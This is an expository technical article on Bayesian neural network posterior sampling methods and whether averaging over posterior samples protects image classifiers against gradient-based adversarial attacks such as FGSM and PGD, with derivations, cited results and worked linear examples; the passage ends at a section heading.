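# Adversarial vulnerability of Bayesian posterior samplers in deep learning

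## Posterior samples and white-box attacks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data. Bayesian training keeps many settings, each in proportion to how well it agrees with the data and with prior assumptions, and the network predicts by averaging their predictions. Much of the appeal is the uncertainty estimate, since disagreement between the settings about an input gives the user a reason to distrust the answer.

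An attacker can often make a deep network misclassify an input by changing it very slightly in a carefully chosen direction, even though a person would notice no difference. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Some argue that Bayesian averaging protects a network against adversarial examples, while others have used standard attacks to break Bayesian neural networks. The results depend largely on how the researchers obtained the networks they averaged and how much the attacker knew about them.

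### From a posterior to a prediction

Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights in a network, which for a modern image classifier runs to millions of numbers, and $D$ for the training data. Before training, the modeller chooses a prior $p(\theta)$, commonly a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero for every weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is the distribution over weights given the prior and the training data:

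$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is the obstacle. Computing $p(D)$ means adding up the numerator over every possible setting of millions of weights, and nobody can do that for a deep network. The numerator alone is easy to evaluate, and samplers work with its negative logarithm,

$$U(\theta)=-\log p(D\mid\theta)-\log p(\theta)$$

$U$ is called the potential energy, a term borrowed from physics. Plausible weights have low energy. For a classifier with a Gaussian prior, $U$ is the usual training loss, summed over the data, plus a penalty on large weights.

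A posterior sample is one complete set of network weights drawn from the posterior, or from an approximation to it. To classify a new input $x$, the user runs it through $S$ such networks and averages the class probabilities that come out. The result is the posterior predictive mean:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p\big(y\mid x,\theta^{(s)}\big)$$

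If three samples give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the posterior predictive mean for "cat" is 0.6. Real samples can disagree more sharply. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, drew samples for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On some test images, the probability of the true label swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 across successive samples, so the average prediction was uncertain even though each sample's prediction was confident.

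The two main ways to approximate the integral are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which uses sampling, and variational inference, which uses optimisation (*Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2021).

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

An MCMC method produces a chain of weight settings, each depending only on the one before. In the long run, the chain visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version proposes a small random step and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the posterior densities after and before the step. The unknown $p(D)$ cancels in this ratio, so the method doesn't need to compute it. But with millions of weights, small random steps explore the posterior very slowly.

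Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) replaces the random step with a long, directed one. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the current weight setting $\theta$, and the surface's height is the potential energy. HMC adds an artificial momentum $r$, with one component for every weight, and each iteration has three parts.

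1. Draw a fresh momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Simulate the motion of the puck for $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $h$. Each one makes a half-step in momentum, a full step in position, and another half-step in momentum:

$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+h\,r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$$

3. Compare the total energy $H(\theta,r)=U(\theta)+\tfrac12\,r\cdot r$ at the start with its value at the end point $(\theta^*,r^*)$, and move to the end point with probability

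$$\min\big\{1,\;\exp\big[H(\theta,r)-H(\theta^*,r^*)\big]\big\}$$

If a proposal is rejected, the chain stays where it was and counts the old setting again. A perfect simulation would conserve total energy, so every proposal would be accepted. Finite steps introduce an error, which the acceptance step corrects. In a two-dimensional example of Neal's, 25 leapfrog steps of size 0.25 end with an energy error of 0.41, which gives an acceptance probability of $e^{-0.41}$, or 0.66. Fresh momentum matters as much as the acceptance step because without it the total energy would stay nearly constant, and the chain could never reach a potential energy above its starting total.

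HMC has no bias in the limit of an infinitely long chain, but every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the entire training set. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on 512 TPU chips to give other researchers a reference. They set the trajectory length to $\pi/2$ times the standard deviation of the prior, which, at the step size they needed ($10^{-5}$), meant 70,248 leapfrog steps for each posterior sample on CIFAR-10. Larger steps would have required less computation, but in trial runs the average acceptance probability fell from 72.2 per cent at $10^{-5}$ to 12.5 per cent at $5\times10^{-4}$. The full run had three chains, each with 50 discarded samples and 240 kept ones, and took as much computation as over 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The network had 20 layers, which was small even in 2021. Izmailov and colleagues say that HMC is not a practical method for most deep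 learning.

An HMC chain may cover only part of the posterior over network weights, which has many modes, or regions of high density separated by regions of low density. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes HMC as a local sampler that explores a basin well but does not reliably cross the energy barriers between basins. Measurements by Izmailov and colleagues only partly support this. They compared the variation within each chain to the variation across chains, using a standard diagnostic whose value is near 1 when a single chain covers what several would. The value was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some of the weights, so the chains had settled in different places. They interpret this to mean that a chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes, but that even within the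 connected region it explores, the networks' predictions vary considerably.

HMC also needs tuning. With too few leapfrog steps the chain falls back into a random walk, and with too many the trajectory loops round and wastes the effort. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, introduced, chooses the number of steps automatically. The idea is to stop once further motion would bring the puck back towards its starting point, which happens when

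$$(\theta^*-\theta)\cdot r^*<0$$

Stopping at the first such moment would break the reversibility that HMC needs to sample correctly. NUTS therefore extends the path by 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, each time choosing at random whether to go forwards or backwards in simulated time. It stops when some stretch of the path begins to double back, then picks the next sample from the points visited. A separate routine adjusts the step size during the early part of the run. NUTS is the default sampler in most probabilistic programming libraries, but it changes little for deep networks. It removes the hand-tuning but still requires full-data gradients and remains as local as HMC.

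### Samplers that use minibatches

Ordinary deep learning avoids full-data gradients by estimating them from a minibatch, a small random subset of the training examples. Stochastic gradient MCMC does the same. Write $\ell_j(\theta)$ for the loss on training example $j$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With $N$ training examples and a minibatch $\mathcal B$ of size $B$, the estimate scales the minibatch gradient up to the size of the full data set and adds the contribution of the prior:

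$$\widehat{\nabla U}(\theta)=\frac{N}{B}\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}\nabla\ell_j(\theta)\;-\;\nabla\log p(\theta)$$

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, takes a gradient step with this estimate and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ of a precise size:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-h\,\widehat{\nabla U}(\theta)+\sqrt{2h}\;\xi$$

Without the last term, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which settles near a minimum of $U$. The noise keeps the weights moving, so over time they spread across the plausible region.

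An SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step. In the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, SGLD took 10,000 passes through the data to yield 900 samples, while HMC took 60 million passes. They note that SGLD is inexact because it omits the acceptance step and because noise in the minibatch gradient disturbs the distribution that the chain settles into. Smaller steps reduce the second problem. The variance of the added noise is proportional to $h$ and that of the minibatch noise to $h^2$, so the added noise dominates as $h$ shrinks. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* that a fixed step leaves a permanent bias, while a step that shrinks towards zero removes the bias but makes the chain explore ever more slowly. In practice people often fix the step size and accept the bias.

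Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) brings back the momentum. Minibatch noise acts on a frictionless puck like a random wind and would blow it further and further away. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2014) adds friction to counter this, and changes the picture from ice hockey to street hockey. With a velocity $v$, a friction $c$ between 0 and 1, and an estimate $\hat b$ of the minibatch noise, one step is

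$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+v,\qquad v\leftarrow(1-c)\,v-h\,\widehat{\nabla U}(\theta)+\sqrt{2(c-\hat b)\,h}\;\xi$$

At $c=1$ and $\hat b=0$, the old velocity disappears and SGHMC becomes SGLD. The friction could cancel the minibatch noise exactly if the user knew that noise exactly. Nobody does, as *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains, so SGHMC samples have a bias that vanishes only as the step size goes to zero.

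Both methods tend to stay where they started. The small steps that keep the bias down also keep the chain from crossing between modes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, ran SGLD on a toy distribution, a grid of 25 Gaussian bumps in the plane, and after 50,000 iterations each chain was still confined to the bumps near its starting point. Their remedy, cyclical sampling, is a step size that repeatedly jumps up and then falls. Over $K$ iterations divided into $M$ cycles, with a largest step $h_0$, the step at iteration $k$ is

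$$h_k=\frac{h_0}{2}\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(k-1,\lceil K/M\rceil)}{\lceil K/M\rceil}\right)+1\right]$$

In the first part of each cycle, while the steps are large, the method adds no noise. This phase is plain optimisation, intended to leave the current mode and find another. After a set fraction of the cycle (a quarter, in the toy example), the method adds noise again and collects SGLD or SGHMC samples until the cycle ends. The whole run takes as much computation as a single ordinary chain. The bias does not go away. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound with one term that shrinks with a longer run and another, proportional to $h_0$, that does not, and their analysis leaves out the noise-free phase. Samples from different cycles may come from different modes, but nothing guarantees that the chain visits modes in proportion to their posterior weight.

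Izmailov and colleagues measured how far the predictions from these shortcuts are from HMC's, using the same network on CIFAR-10. In the table below, agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class, and total variation is the average distance between their class probabilities (0 means identical). The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Test accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
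|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
| Variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |

The minibatch samplers nearly match HMC in accuracy. Their predicted probabilities differ noticeably more from HMC's, with cyclical sampling coming closest. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that one should be very careful about judging true Bayesian neural networks by the behavior of an approximate method. This warning also applies to experiments on attacks.

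The last row of the table covers variational inference, the main alternative to sampling. It picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and uses optimisation to find the member that best matches the posterior. Drawing new weight settings from the fitted Gaussian then takes almost no computation, but a single Gaussian covers only one mode and ignores correlations between weights. Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. The Monte Carlo version leaves it on at prediction time and averages several passes, each with a different random set of units missing. One can interpret this as a crude form of variational inference in which every "sample" is the same trained network with some units removed.

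### Which samplers are practical in 2025 and 2026

In *Position*, a May 2026 position paper, Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling no longer deserves the reputation for needing extreme amounts of computation that it gained from the HMC experiment of 2021. They cite recent comparisons in which each chain starts from a network already optimised by ordinary training, and sampling then takes roughly as long as that training did. Older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. Most current uses involve networks with millions of weights, not billions. Their examples include an 11.2-million-weight image network with 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90 per cent for a deep ensemble (which averages the predictions of independently trained networks), and a 73-million-weight image network with better-calibrated probabilities than its baseline. In the largest example, fine-tuning the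 language model Llama 3, the sampler covered 218 million of 8 billion weights.

This is advocacy, and its evidence should be discounted somewhat. Two of the four experiments in the summary table come from a study with Sommer as first author. The Llama results are mixed, since SGHMC was clearly better than ordinary training at detecting unfamiliar inputs but had a higher loss on English text (4.40 against 4.20). Still, the claim that an ordinary research budget is enough to draw posterior samples for a mid-sized image classifier looks well supported, and most attack experiments use classifiers of that size.

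The samplers behind these results mostly drop the acceptance step, and Sommer and Rügamer defend this. They argue that in very high dimensions, strict acceptance causes so many rejections that the few distinct samples left give a poor average, and that a bad starting point or too few samples usually causes more error than finite steps do. They also prefer many parallel chains to one long chain, even a cyclical one. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network on a realistic budget. So "a sample from the posterior" in a recent paper nearly always means a sample from a distribution that approximates the posterior, and it is hard to check how close the approximation is.

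Prediction is now the larger computational burden because every new input has to pass through every stored network. Sommer and Rügamer put this burden at up to 1,000 times that of a single network, even with the work spread over parallel processors. Users often reduce it by keeping only every tenth or hundredth sample, which Sommer and Rügamer criticise because it throws information away. This thinning also determines how many networks an attacker has to deal with.

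Recent work on SGLD mostly addresses its sensitivity to step size and minibatch size. Mensch and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with a random step that moves each weight up or down by exactly $\sqrt{2h}$. The gradient affects only the probability of each direction, so one unusual minibatch cannot move the weights far. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, shorten the step automatically where gradients are large. On a small network for handwritten digits, this helped slightly with a sharply peaked prior (accuracy rose from 98.03 to 98.12 per cent) and made no real difference with a Gaussian one. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, showed that several published adaptive samplers can have a substantial bias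 even with vanishing steps and full batches, despite theorems to the contrary. Rajpal and colleagues reweight their samples to avoid that error, but a bias proportional to the step size remains.

Many samplers in this literature are called "robust", but the word has several meanings. Mensch and colleagues use it in their title to mean that the sampler stays stable when minibatches are small and gradients noisy. Rajpal and colleagues use "robustness" to mean tolerance of large step sizes. Elsewhere it can mean accuracy on blurred or grainy images. None of these properties is resistance to adversarially chosen inputs, and a sampler could have all three without it.

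### Attacks on the input

An attacker also uses gradients, but to change the input while holding the weights fixed, whereas a sampler uses them to change the weights while holding the data fixed.

Let $x$ be an input that the model classifies correctly as $y$, and let $\mathcal L(x,y)$ be the model's loss on it, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to $y$. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that the model classifies wrongly although it lies within a small distance of $x$:

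$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The symbol on the left is the largest change to any single component of the input, such as one colour value of one pixel. The attack radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker is allowed. For colour photographs it is often 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale, which is hard to see. Some experiments measure the change by Euclidean distance instead, and radii under the two measures are not comparable.

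The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every component by the full allowance in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(x,y)\big)$$

If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the best possible attack, and it would raise the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient components. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so thousands of tiny changes that each raise the loss can add up to a large effect. This is the usual first explanation of why invisible changes work.

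Real losses curve, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any component outside the radius back to its edge and keeps pixel values within their legal range. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points inside the radius. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, so stopping only FGSM is weak evidence that a defence works.

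Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This number depends on the attack as well as the model. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists within the radius, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Both methods also fail when the gradient is zero or misleading, which is called gradient masking. Measured robust accuracy can then be high even though many adversarial inputs exist.

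### What a white-box attacker holds

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model. For an ordinary network, this means having the architecture and weights and being able to compute any gradient. A sampled Bayesian neural network has no single set of weights, so the term can mean two things.

In one case, the attacker has the stored samples. For example, the operator runs a sampler once, saves 100 weight settings, and averages the predictions of those same 100 networks on every query. The averaged network is a deterministic function, so the attacker can compute its output exactly, and can compute its exact input gradient by differentiating the averaged prediction.

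In the other case, the attacker lacks the file but can draw fresh samples. For example, an operator might publish the architecture, prior, training data and sampling code but keep the saved weights private. The attacker runs the sampler to get 100 different networks from approximately the same posterior, then attacks their average, hoping that the result also fools the operator's average. This resembles a transfer attack, which is computed on one model and used against another, but here both models estimate the same average.

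Stored samples are an easier target because the attacker can exploit weaknesses specific to those networks. When there are only a few samples, PGD may find an input that fools them but would not fool a new set. Such an attack threatens the deployed system, but it is weaker evidence about the posterior itself. If an attack computed on one set of samples also succeeds against a separate set, the weakness comes from something that the posterior's networks share. Claims about the posterior therefore need to be tested on separate samples, while claims about a deployed product need to be tested on the samples it stores.

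The difference between having the operator's samples and drawing new ones shrinks as the number of samples grows. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent samples, so two averages over 1,000 independent networks are nearly the same function. Samples from a single chain are correlated, however, and 1,000 of them may reduce the error only as much as a few dozen independent ones. The attacker's choice of chain then matters too. Continuing the operator's chain, which requires at least its last state, would give networks from the same region of weight space. A new chain from a random start may end up in another mode, and the attack would then have to transfer from that mode to the operator's networks.

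An attacker who holds all the stored samples needs a gradient through each of them at every PGD step. For the 720 CIFAR-10 networks of Izmailov and colleagues, a 40-step attack on one image takes 28,800 gradient computations, which is tedious but feasible. Drawing one fresh HMC sample of the same quality would take 70,248 gradients over the whole training set. An attacker who had to do that would almost certainly settle for SGLD or an ensemble of ordinary networks, and so would be attacking a rougher approximation than the one the operator uses. With variational inference or Monte Carlo dropout, fresh draws take almost no computation for either side. The operator can draw new networks for every query, which leaves no stored set to steal, so the attacker has to find an input that fools networks that have not been drawn yet.

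## The argument that averaging over the posterior cancels attack gradients

A gradient attack on a posterior average needs a change to the input that raises the loss for many of the sampled networks at once. If half of the networks do worse when a pixel brightens and the other half do worse when it darkens, the two effects can cancel, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea as a theorem in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. The same six researchers gave a fuller proof in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022).

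Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, describe a growing body of work that treats the inherent robustness of Bayesian neural networks as a well-known fact, and a comparison table in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) still lists them as less sensitive to adversarial attacks than ordinary networks. Feng and colleagues reject the robustness claims but call the theory of vanishing gradients correct. These positions are compatible because the theorem is about the slope of an average at the data points, and an attacker can move away from those points.

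### Gradients that point off the data surface

Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, so each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. But many pixels near the border are black in every training image, so the data never vary in those directions. The theory therefore treats the data as lying on a smooth surface $\mathcal M$ (a manifold) with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Any small change to an image has a part along the surface, which leads to other plausible images, and a part perpendicular to it, which leads to images the data source would never produce.

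Suppose a network fits perfectly, so that its loss is zero at every point of the surface and not only at the training examples. Moving along the surface then leaves the loss unchanged, and only the perpendicular part of the gradient can remain:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L=\nabla_x^{\perp}\mathcal L\quad\text{on }\mathcal M$$

Carbone and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks on such a network must push the input off the data surface. If the data filled the whole neighbourhood of an image, the loss would be zero everywhere in it, and an attack would have no gradient to follow. A low-dimensional data surface is therefore necessary for this kind of vulnerability, but not sufficient, because the network may also be flat in the perpendicular directions.

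Perfect fit is a strong assumption. Both papers rely on earlier convergence results, according to which gradient descent on an infinitely wide network reaches zero loss on the entire surface as the training data grows without limit.

Taken literally, the zero-loss condition also leaves nothing for averaging to cancel, because each network's loss gradient is already zero. The gradient of the squared loss $(f-y)^2$ with respect to the input $x$ is $2(f-y)\nabla_x f$, which is zero wherever the output $f$ equals the target $y$, however steep the network is. The same holds for any smooth nonnegative loss, since a point where it reaches zero is a minimum. By this reasoning, even a single fragile network would count as robust.

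The claim has real content for the negative log-probability loss, known as cross-entropy, which Carbone and colleagues used in their attacks. In a two-class problem, let $f$ be the network's raw score for the correct class (its logit) and $p$ the probability that the score translates into. Then

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L=-(1-p)\,\nabla_x f$$

Cross-entropy reaches zero only at $p=1$, which requires an infinite score, so the factor $1-p$ is always above zero in a real network. At $p=0.99$ the loss gradient is only a hundredth of the score gradient, but its signs are the same, so FGSM is as strong as before. Bortolussi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by stating their main theorem for the output $f$ instead of the loss. Either way, the argument depends on whether the perpendicular slopes of $f$ cancel across the posterior.

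### Mirror-image networks

Training data on the surface determine a network's outputs there but not its slope perpendicular to the surface. Two networks can therefore agree on every realistic image while their outputs change in opposite directions as the input leaves the surface.

Carbone and colleagues prove that every infinitely wide, perfectly fitting network has such a partner. If the network has perpendicular gradient $v$ at some data point, another set of weights gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface and gradient $-v$ at that point. They construct the partner by adding a small local correction to the network's function that is zero on the surface but has the slope off the surface needed to change $v$ to $-v$. An infinitely wide network can represent the corrected function because such networks can approximate any smooth function. For example, if all the data lie on the flat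 surface $x_2=0$ and the network computes $f(x_1,x_2)$, its partner computes $f(x_1,-x_2)$.

Gradients don't necessarily cancel just because each network has a partner. Suppose the posterior contained only networks with slope $+1$ and slope $-1$, and three quarters of its probability lay on $+1$. The average slope would be 0.5, even though each network had a mirror image. The 2020 paper deals with this by assuming a flat prior. Two networks that agree on the surface have the same likelihood, so under a flat prior they also have the same posterior density. But equal density at two weight settings doesn't make the two slopes equally probable, because far more weight settings might produce one slope than the other.

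In 2020 Carbone and colleagues presented the vanishing average gradient as a theorem, but in the later paper they describe it as a conjecture based on a proof that the opposite network exists. They add that the gradients cancel only if the set of weights with a given slope has the same posterior probability as the set with the opposite slope. Their new proof shows that the average gradient vanishes, but for a narrower class of data surfaces.

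### The proof through Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A Bayesian neural network with independent, suitably scaled Gaussian priors converges to a Gaussian process as its layers become wider. Bortolussi and colleagues use this fact to replace the intractable posterior over weights with a formula.

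For regression with training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, targets $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and observation noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average prediction of the posterior is a weighted sum of kernels:

$$m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=\big(K(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}y$$

Here $K(X,X)$ is the matrix of covariances between training inputs. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ do not depend on the test input $x$, so the slope of the average comes entirely from the kernels. Take a kernel that depends on the dot product, $K(x,x')=g(x\cdot x')$, and a direction $v$ perpendicular to the data surface. Each term in the slope along $v$ then contains

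$$v\cdot\nabla_x K(x,x_i)=g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)$$

If the surface is a linear subspace (a flat sheet through the origin), then $v$ is perpendicular to every training input. Each $v\cdot x_i$ is therefore zero, and so is the sum. The kernel of a fully connected network also depends on the lengths of $x$ and $x'$, which adds a term containing $v\cdot x$, also zero for the same reason. Classification has no closed formula for the coefficients, but the average score is still a weighted sum of kernels, so the argument still applies.

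This result holds for any number of training points. With limited data, the gradient along the surface may not vanish, but following it leads to other realistic images that the network gets wrong, which are ordinary test errors. Bortolussi and colleagues also stress that only the mean of the perpendicular gradient vanishes. The gradient generally still varies from network to network, so an attacker could break the individual networks one at a time.

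For a flat surface, a symmetry argument gives the same result without infinite width. It applies to a fully connected network whose first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance. Reflecting every input through the data surface leaves the training data unchanged, because they lie on the surface. Reflecting the first-layer weights instead has the same effect on the network's function, and it leaves the prior density unchanged because this prior is the same in every direction. Every set of weights therefore has a mirror image with exactly the same posterior probability, which is what the 2020 argument lacked. The average prediction is then equal at mirror-image points on either side of the surface, so its perpendicular slope at the surface is zero. It can still rise or fall steeply farther from the surface.

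### What each assumption contributes

| Assumption | Step that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Unlimited training data | The network fits the whole surface, so the gradient along it disappears |
| Infinite width | The network can fit exactly, has a mirror-image partner, and converges to a Gaussian process |
| Independent Gaussian priors | Convergence to a Gaussian process (the 2020 paper uses a flat prior to give partners equal posterior density) |
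| Data on a linear subspace | The perpendicular direction is at right angles to every training input, so each term of the slope is zero |
| Averaging over the exact posterior | Opposite slopes receive equal weight |

The linear subspace is the hardest of these assumptions to defend for images. If two photographs lie on a linear subspace, so does every blend of them, and most blends do not look like photographs. Bortolussi and colleagues reply that with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, so the surface would only need to be nearly flat in each neighbourhood. This is reasonable, but they do not bound the error, and on some curved surfaces the attack gradients do not cancel at all.

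Suppose the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and the network uses ReLU units without bias terms. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling the input to such a network doubles its output. At a data point $x$, the network's slope in the outward direction, perpendicular to the sphere, therefore equals its output $f(x)$. All networks that fit the data have the same output at $x$, so they have the same outward slope there, and averaging over them leaves that slope unchanged.

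Exact averaging is also infeasible for large networks. Both papers predict that variational inference should give some protection, depending on the quality of the approximation. They predict none from bootstrap ensembles, which train each network on a random resample of the data, because resampling makes the networks differ along the surface rather than perpendicular to it. Even with exact samples, averaging over a finite number of them does not fully cancel the gradients, and both papers concede that FGSM could use a tiny remainder if its signs were still informative.

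Carbone and colleagues hope that high accuracy indicates that a real network is close to the limit, but they admit that there is no rigorous way to measure how close it is.

### A linear model with one unused input

A model with two inputs shows what the theorem guarantees and what it leaves open. Let the prediction be

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

and suppose that $x_2=0$ in every training example. The data contain enough noise-free examples to determine $w_1$ exactly, but $w_2$ is always multiplied by zero and never affects the fit. If its prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, written $N(0,s^2)$, then its posterior is $N(0,s^2)$ as well. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove the corresponding result for neural networks. If an input is zero throughout the training set and the prior treats the weights as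 independent, the first-layer weights attached to that input keep their prior distribution. The black border pixels of MNIST are a real case.

Now an attacker changes $x_2$ from 0 to $\delta$. The prediction of each sampled model moves by $w_2\delta$, so almost every sample is sensitive to the change. The average prediction does not move, since $w_2$ has mean zero. The squared loss of a single sample was zero and becomes $(w_2\delta)^2$, and its average over the posterior is

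$$\mathbb E\big[(w_2\delta)^2\big]=s^2\delta^2$$

The derivative of this expected loss is $2s^2\delta$, which is zero at the data point, so a gradient attack that starts there gets no signal. But every other value of $x_2$ within the attack radius has a higher expected loss, and the loss is highest at the edge. With $s=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the expected loss is 0.25. A zero gradient at the data point is therefore not evidence that the attack radius contains no harmful input.

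Cross-entropy behaves similarly, and the cancellation is nontrivial because the individual gradients are nonzero. If $w_1x_1$ is the score for the correct class and $p$ is the corresponding probability, the loss gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $-(1-p)w_2$ for each posterior sample. These gradients average to zero, but for small $\delta$ the expected loss still rises by about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)s^2\delta^2$.

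In the 2020 argument, mirror-image networks have equal density because the prior is flat. In the example here, flattening the prior means increasing $s$, which makes the expected loss away from the data grow without limit, even though the cancellation at the data point stays perfect.

An operator who answers each query with one randomly drawn model incurs the full expected loss, but one who averages predictions avoids it because the average still equals $w_1x_1$. For a linear two-class model, the average probability of the correct class falls towards one half as $\delta$ grows but by symmetry never drops below it, so the predicted class does not change. The linear model is thus a favourable case for Bayesian averaging, yet *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) found that a posterior built from an adversarial loss was consistently more robust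 than the classical one.

A single ReLU unit is enough to remove the protection. Suppose its input is $1+w_2x_2$, with $w_2$ drawn from $N(0,1)$. At $x_2=0$ its output is 1 for every sample. Its average output rises to 1.08 at $x_2=1$ and 1.40 at $x_2=2$, because the unit sets negative inputs to zero. The slope of the average is zero at $x_2=0$ and 0.24 at $x_2=1$. If a user raises an alarm whenever the average exceeds 1.2, moving $x_2$ from 0 to 2 triggers a false alarm, even though an attacker would compute a gradient of zero at the original input.

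A shift of 2 in one input may exceed the attack radius, but the attacker can spread the change over many inputs. The sum of 100 independent weights has a standard deviation ten times that of one weight, so moving 100 unused inputs by 0.2 each has the same effect as moving one by 2. The effect is smaller under priors whose variance shrinks with the number of inputs, as the Gaussian-process limit requires.

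An attack can succeed even where the theorem holds, because PGD's random starting points almost never lie on the data surface, and the theorem does not cover gradients at points off the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues plot the gradient for a Gaussian process trained on data along the line $x_1=x_2$. The average slope perpendicular to the line is zero on the line but not away from it.

The symmetry also depends on where the data lie. Add a bias term $b$ to the linear model, give it the same prior as $w_2$, and let $x_2=1$ in every training example, as if the unused pixels were white instead of black. The data now determine only the sum $w_2+b$. If the fit requires a sum of 3, $w_2$ and $b$ each have a posterior mean of 1.5. The average prediction then has a slope of 1.5 in a direction in which the data never vary, and FGSM can exploit it. The theorem specifies a linear subspace to exclude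 cases like this one, where the data lie on a flat surface that does not pass through the origin. A kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs would not have this problem, but the kernels of fully connected networks do not have that form.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also start from the fact that weights in unused directions keep their prior, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the robustness theorem. They compare the posterior average with the most probable network, which maximises the posterior density. In the linear example, that network has $w_2=0$ and ignores $x_2$. They prove that for ReLU networks the average prediction depends on how far an input lies off the subspace, while the most probable network's prediction does not. On MNIST, adding random noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary least hurt the HMC average but hardly affected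 the most probable network.

The result from Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues weakens the idea that averaging must be safer than ordinary training, although random noise is not an adversarial attack and they note that adversarial changes are usually much smaller than the shifts they study. The comparison depends heavily on whether the ordinary network had a penalty on large weights, because without one an unused weight stays at its random starting value. It also depends on the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a black border alone leaves none of its weights undetermined. The unused directions that matter in such a network are regularities shared by every small patch of every image.

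### Gal and Smith's conditions for an ideal classifier

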